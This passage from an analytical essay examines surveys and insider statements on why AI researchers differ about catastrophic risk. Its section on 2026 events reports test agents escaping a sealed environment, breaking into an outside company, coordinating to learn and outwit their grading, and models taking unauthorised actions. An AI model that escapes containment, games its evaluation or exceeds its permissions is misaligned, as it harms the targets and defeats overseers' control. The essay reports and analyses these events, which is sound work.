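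| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were nearly five times as likely as the public to be positive about AI, as one would expect of people who chose the work. But twice as many scientists were ambivalent as positive. If they were protecting their field's reputation, most should have been positive, since telling a stranger that your own technology carries high risks does little to defend it. However, the study covered social risks in general, and a person might be frank about bias or job losses while dismissing extinction.

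A survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, like Etzioni's 2016 survey of its Fellows, asked about the technology rather than the danger. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many researchers evidently share this view, which is LeCun's first objection.

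At the other end are people who study AI risk for a living. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which one very bad cyberattack might cause. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that the experts specialise in assessing AI risk, and warns against adding the figures up because the categories overlap. If people who work on risk also tend to worry about it, this panel can't represent machine learning researchers.

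Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on the newest poll, in which Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online in early October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies. Almost 40% wanted the most advanced development to slow down. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, another third found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% said it was not plausible at all. Even if the 103 researchers were a fair sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The share who wanted a slowdown is close to the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 round, when another 34% wanted a faster one.

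### Does reading more make people worry more?

Krueger thought his colleagues didn't know the arguments, and Field set out to measure this. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

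Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% more knew a little, and some of the rest had at least heard the name.

A correlation of −0.23 is modest, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and a handful of people may be responsible for much of it. About 9% of Field's sample, or ten people at most, were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. On the five-point scale for "overstated", they averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27, which implies a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. If being a safety researcher also correlated at 0.5 with knowing the term, which is a plausible guess,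 the safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between familiarity and agreement. Familiarity might then make no difference among everybody else. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would settle this.

Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. This argument has well-known replies, including Russell's about the robot that fetches coffee, and people who have encountered them seem less likely to rely on it. This more specific result is harder to explain away, but the comparison includes the same safety researchers.

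Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages and then had them rate the nine statements again. Three passages were warnings, one each by Russell, Bill Joy (a computer scientist) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher). The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention general AI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the passages differed little in their effect.

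This result counts against unfamiliarity as the main obstacle, and Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to revise their beliefs. Neither conclusion is secure, because only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Each passage therefore had about 22 readers, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took under five minutes, while Gates's interviews, which lasted up to an hour, seem to have changed more people's views.

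Some comments on the passages were sharp. One person objected to an argument that extended a trend on a graph, writing that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that". The commenter's reason was that, by the same logic, Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics, so a trend can always hit a limit that the graph does not show. The neuroscientist in Gates's interviews had made the same point politely.

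The answers also show that agreeing with a statement of concern need not mean being very worried. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but anyone who quotes the 77% as a measure of alarm should quote the 43% too.

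### Companies and universities

If researchers played down the danger to protect their income, company staff should be more dismissive than academics. The UCL figures and Field's allow several comparisons.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest worry is hype (UCL) | 4% | 7% |
| Greatest worry is jobs (UCL) | 7% | 9% |
| Greatest worry is the environment (UCL) | 2% | 0% |
| Companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work (UCL) | 47% | 43% |
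| "Catastrophic risks are overstated", average from 1 to 5 (Field) | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Safety work slows progress and wastes time", average from 1 to 5 (Field) | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Company staff in the UCL sample were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This and Field's result on overstated risks are both in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But Field had fewer than 20 people from industry, and a difference of 0.3 in a group that small could be chance. His industry respondents also agreed least of any group that safety work is a waste of time, even less than the safety researchers, who averaged 2.14.

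The question about training data tests the funding explanation better than any question about extinction, because a rule that companies must get permission for every text and image would cost AI companies a great deal. If salaries bent people's judgment, company staff should have rejected the rule. But almost as many of them supported it as academics did, and O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors. Perhaps respondents saw this as a moral question, and people are readier to disagree with an employer about morality than about whether its product is safe. The answers about the environment fit the funding explanation better. Data centres use a great deal of power, and hardly anyone paid by a company put the environment first among their worries. But few people in universities did either, and those who care most about energy use may avoid company jobs.

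Researchers in both sectors responded similarly to two other statements, that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Gates found no difference between company and university researchers either. These comparisons suggest that employers have little, if any, effect on researchers' stated views. But none of the samples included many staff from the leading laboratories, the companies that matter most.

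### Gender, belief in general AI, and years in the field

In the UCL survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% against 4%), and more likely to think that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected such a difference, on the theory that people at the margins of a field see its problems differently. Such people could also be less defensive, since someone who has never felt fully at home in a profession has less of an identity to protect. But biased systems also harm women more often, which is reason enough for them to worry. In the 2022 language-processing survey, women were more likely than men to agree that catastrophe was plausible. Feeling like outsiders might explain this, but so might women's well-documented tendency to rate many kinds of risk higher than men do.

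People's expectations of the technology make a larger difference. In the UCL sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. The team compared 51 categories across five groupings, apparently without correcting for the number of tests, so about a dozen differences would look significant by chance. These two are probably too large to be among them. They fit reasoned disagreement, but they also fit the account based on AI winters, since researchers who doubt AGI more often named hype as their greatest worry.

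Yet those who think AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing in the technology goes with both more fear and more eagerness, probably in different people. Field found a related pattern. Participants who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4 out of 5), and those who never wanted it built tended to disagree (1.8). Whether an off-switch would work is a question of fact, so people's answers should not depend on what they want. People who believe the switch works may sensibly want AGI soon as a result, or they may believe it works because they want AGI soon, which is motivated reasoning. Either explanation could also apply, in reverse, to people who never want AGI built. A single survey can't show which came first, but surveying the same people again a year or two later might.

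The surveys are least helpful on the effect of experience, although the threat to self-image should be greatest for researchers with the longest careers. Field recorded years of experience, with a median of about five among academics, but his published comparisons group people by job, familiarity and preferred timing. Gates's better-cited interviewees accepted the arguments slightly more often, though most of them were young. Even if better data showed that older researchers dismiss the risk more often, the cause could be their memories of the AI winters rather than a threat to their self-image. A survey could separate these explanations by also asking about AI's predicted benefits, which people who remember the winters should doubt as well.

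In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Nearly half of the optimists were therefore willing to say, at least anonymously, that their own technology might end in catastrophe.

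### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, offered an explanation of confident dismissal that does not depend on anyone feeling threatened. He had studied how Americans judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems were unsure of the accuracy figures because they knew how much guesswork went into them. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures were confident. Critics and people who favoured bombers were doubtful. Uncertainty was therefore high among those closest to the work, lower at a middle distance and high again among those furthest away. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough.

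Machine learning researchers in universities may have moved into MacKenzie's certainty trough. In 2012 they built the best systems. Now a few companies do, and most academics study or apply models that somebody else trained. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, these academics, and engineers who build products on such models, should be more confident than the people who train them. This explanation overlaps with the defensiveness hypothesis, because people in the trough are committed to the programme as well as distant from its details. But on MacKenzie's account they would be confident even if they had nothing to lose, because they don't see the problems that arise in training.

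O'Donovan and colleagues say that their results support MacKenzie's curve, and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about the technology, but their numbers don't show this very clearly. When asked about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", against 5% of researchers. On benefits, 36% of the public said AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, and under 1% of researchers agreed. The public's doubt might be the far end of MacKenzie's curve. The large ambivalent group that Bao and colleagues found among scientists is better evidence, but ambivalence is not the same as uncertainty, because a person can be quite sure that a technology is both very useful and very dangerous.

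None of these surveys compares researchers by how closely they work on training large models, so they can't show whether there is a trough within the field, where it would have to be. The closest evidence is the UCL finding that company staff are more likely to say the public worries too much, but "company" there covers everything from frontier laboratories to firms that sell scheduling software. AI Impacts, which already collects probabilities from thousands of people, could test this directly by also asking how closely they work on training large models and how much they trust their own answers. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the most confident answers, whether close to zero or close to certainty, would come from people one step away from that work.

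## Warnings from staff at the leading AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The surveys reached few people at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models. In 2025 and 2026 many of their staff warned about the danger of AI, some under their own names and while still working there. The simplest form of the defensiveness hypothesis predicts instead that they would deny the danger most firmly, because they have the most invested in the work.

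### Twenty-five interviews about self-improving AI

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, who had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts, interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI systems that do AI research. Some people expect such systems to cause an intelligence explosion, in which each system designs a better successor, faster every time, until the process no longer needs people. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that 20 of the 25 placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

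Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated research. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. There were exceptions in both groups, as one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and one company researcher expected gradual change. The surveys had found much smaller differences between companies and universities.

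The sceptics mostly gave substantive reasons. In 16 interviews, people doubted explosive growth because of technical limits, such as a shortage of computing power or data. Field often asked participants what would change their minds, and some gave specific answers. A researcher at a large technology company said they might take explosive growth more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in areas outside their training.

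The figure of 20 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Field invited 182 people and found many of them through papers or workshops on self-improving AI, so they were likely to think the subject important. He also asked how the risk compared with other AI risks, so a researcher could rank it first while thinking any catastrophe unlikely. He identified the themes alone and used the language model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. His co-author, Krueger, now runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI and says, "We need to stop AI now," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

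### The events of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test graded them and to outwit it. Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions during tests, and both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. LeCun thinks OpenAI's agents were doing what people had asked, but Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic,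 wrote that models had hacked into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". The incidents show that companies can temporarily lose control of their agents, which is far less serious than extinction.

That month, staff at the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and by September Nolan put the number above 1,300. Signing doesn't show that a person expects a catastrophe, and it commits them to little until a government acts. But people protecting their field's reputation would be unlikely to ask the government for ways to slow it down.

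On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

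Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Both men limited their claims to future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that current models are not intelligent enough to cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

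Colleagues had been discussing these fears for some time. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called that a good thing. Six people told the reporters that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

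Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives their behaviour, then published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The table lists some of their estimates alongside those of people who responded to Coxon online.

| Speaker | Position | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
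| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | Extinction or something similar could happen in the next few years |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Doesn't know his probability of extinction, but thinks humanity will need luck |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of extinction, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About the same chance of extinction as a coin toss |

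### Do the insiders know more?

Company researchers said they disagreed with academics partly because they had watched the progress first-hand. One who had left a frontier company told Field that people inside remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false".

Staff also see models before the public does, so Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls it reckless not to take them seriously, while conceding that nobody outside can check such vague warnings. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Jeremie Harris made a similar observation in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (March 2024). He and his colleagues had spoken to more than 200 experts for a report he co-wrote for the US State Department.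 He said that the people who followed the risks most closely, who in many cases knew the most, were often the most worried.

Marks's claim about seniority is only an impression, and other insiders have a different impression. In November 2026 employees at frontier companies complained that executives were "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Both could be right if executives are as worried in private as Coxon says but hide it from their staff as well as the press.

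Insiders have good information about how fast AI is improving, but much less about whether people could control a system far more capable than any that exists, and most of the disagreement is about control. In the same November reporting, based on more than two dozen interviews, Axios found researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic divided. According to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, some thought that people would always be able to outsmart and control the models, however powerful they became, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

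Insiders' forecasts have also failed. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, a forecast people will soon be able to check.

The estimates may also express uncertainty rather than a forecast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a company a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for being enormously unsure about an unprecedented technology. This would fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, since the people closest to the technology would be unsure of it. An equally unsure academic might say that nobody knows, and the two would seem to disagree more than they do.

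### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Palisade acknowledges that it recruited interviewees through its contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. By the time Smartmania reported on the project, Palisade had released 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. It also broadly agrees with Coxon, so it wasn't a neutral interviewer.

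A made-up example shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff, 100 of whom work on safety, and that 80% of the safety staff and 20% of the others are seriously worried. If one in ten worried safety researchers speaks publicly, compared with one in 100 worried people elsewhere, about 12 people will speak out, eight of them from the safety teams. Outsiders will hear only from worried staff, although just 23% of the technical staff are worried.

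Selection also begins before hiring. The Los Angeles Times reports that disagreement over AI's dangers was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and some company researchers told Field that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies. Many of those who now warn about AI probably worried about it before they had any stake in the work. The simple form of the hypothesis might still be true of people who took these jobs without such worries, but they are less likely to speak to Palisade.

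But selection by role can't explain all of the warnings. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and much of the work that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, oversaw had the same aim. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Her peers may be unusual too, but so many people signed the July letter that it's hard to believe only a few safety specialists were worried.

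### The responsible builder

The simple form of the hypothesis assumes that people who build a dangerous technology will feel ashamed of it. That may not hold for people who believe they are building AI carefully so that less careful people don't get there first. They can accept a very high estimate of the danger without losing self-respect, since a greater danger makes careful builders more necessary. "They believe no one else will act responsibly," Coxon wrote of Anthropic's staff, "so they must do it themselves." Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason, and left when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb.

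A responsible builder would feel threatened by other claims, such as that their company is no more careful than its competitors, or that it should stop. Any defensiveness should therefore show in their responses to those claims, and there is some sign of it. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits Anthropic with a better safety culture than its rivals. But he has also met people there who assume they will muddle through because they are better at operations, "unlike those other idiots". Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

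Nolan reports that Pachocki argues people will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe. This argument lets a developer fully accept the danger and treat it as a reason to keep building. Pachocki may be right, and he also favours voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

A company can accept that AI is dangerous and still resist outside control. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says that Anthropic presents itself as "the good guys" but quietly circulated a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. Officials would have to prove an imminent risk to a single court, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin wants more people to put pressure on AI companies, so he isn't a neutral judge of the draft. A company's lobbying is also weak evidence of what its researchers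 believe.

Some of the 2026 statements do not fit this explanation well. Hubinger said that his company, Anthropic, had no plan for the problem he works on, and Zeteo's writers asked whether making one wasn't his job. Someone protecting an image of themselves as a responsible builder would probably not volunteer that their company had no plan. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best", but a loyal employee would say that whether or not it was true.

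Someone who works at a company because they believe it is responsible also has a reason to quit if they see evidence that it isn't. Wiblin thinks the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson is not especially worried about extinction, so his departure was more about how the companies were behaving than about the risk of catastrophe. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, though he is the one who judges whether it does.

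Researchers could test this with a method like the one in the video-game experiments. They could give staff at two companies the same critical safety audit, tell half the staff at each company that it described their own employer and the other half that it described the competitor, and ask everyone to rate its methods. Responsible builders who were defending their self-image would find more faults in the audit if they were told it described their own employer. Employees also know more about their own company, which could affect their ratings, so the audit would have to cover only matters that neither group could check.

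### Are the warnings advertising?

Several of the speakers have responded to the charge that such warnings are marketing, or a bid for regulation that would keep out competitors. Coxon called his warning "not a marketing stunt" and, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said he no longer had anything to gain from promoting Anthropic. Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing", meaning a scheme too clever for its own good. When asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said people should definitely distrust what she says because the company pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

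Speakers' denials that they are advertising are weak evidence, since a person who was advertising would deny it too. Remarks they don't expect the public to hear are more useful. The Anthropic employees who discussed Coxon in a company chat were writing to one another. The staff whose worries appeared in Harris's 2024 report had shared them privately, and the report left out their names and employers, so their complaints did not advertise anything. Harris said many of them feared they would lose their influence over company decisions if they spoke out in public.

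The staff's public statements would also make poor advertising. Coxon accused both of his employers of "gambling with our lives", and Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Customers have little reason to want a product that its makers can't control, even if a company might like it to seem powerful. LeCun thinks the warnings are both wrong and terrible marketing.

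The charge is more plausible for companies than for individual researchers. Executives can permit or encourage talk of danger because it is useful to them, even when their staff are sincere. One company researcher told Field that leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. The leaders could be managing responsibly, or the company could have learned to benefit from its employees' fears, and the interviews can't show which.

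### Do academics have a motive for doubt?

If identity makes company staff readier to accept that AI is dangerous, it may also make academics readier to doubt it. Several of Field's participants said that universities discourage the subject. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher said that in a university "you can't talk about this", for fear of losing funding. A professor said that scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

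These remarks fit the threats to reputation and funding quite well, but they mostly explain why academics keep quiet. A professor who avoids the topic to protect a grant may privately think the danger is real. The company researcher was also describing universities from outside. Field and colleagues trace the academics' scepticism partly to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, which is the AI winters explanation.

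Academics might also have a motive because companies have overtaken them. A professor who accepts that the companies' systems will soon do research must also accept that much university work may not matter for long. The academics in Field's sample tended to think progress would need conceptual breakthroughs, which universities are good at producing, while company researchers tended to think it would be enough to steadily improve existing methods, which companies are good at. Each group expects its own kind of work to be decisive. This could be motivated reasoning on both sides, or each group could be right about the part of the problem it knows best.

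Mathematicians are now in a similar position. Klainerman (2026) wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and released hundreds of other AI-written manuscripts. He rejects both the extinction warnings and the prediction that AI will soon surpass mathematicians. His main objection is that current systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, whereas an intelligence explosion would need a process that sustains itself. He compares this to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but can't get them to keep one another going. The objection is substantive because an AI that kept improving itself without human help would refute it.

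Other parts of the essay look more protective. Klainerman calls the prediction about mathematics irresponsible, particularly because it demoralises young mathematicians, but that has no bearing on whether it is true. He also argues that the real purpose of mathematics is understanding, not proving theorems, just as machines have become good at proving theorems. His argument is respectable, since mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, while Galois's later explanation of why no such formula exists transformed algebra. But Kunda would expect a motivated reasoner to have a respectable argument too, so this doesn't rule out a protective motive.

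Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has as much invested in mathematics as Klainerman but came to the opposite conclusion. In July he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at forming conjectures and definitions, the creative work that Klainerman expects people to keep.
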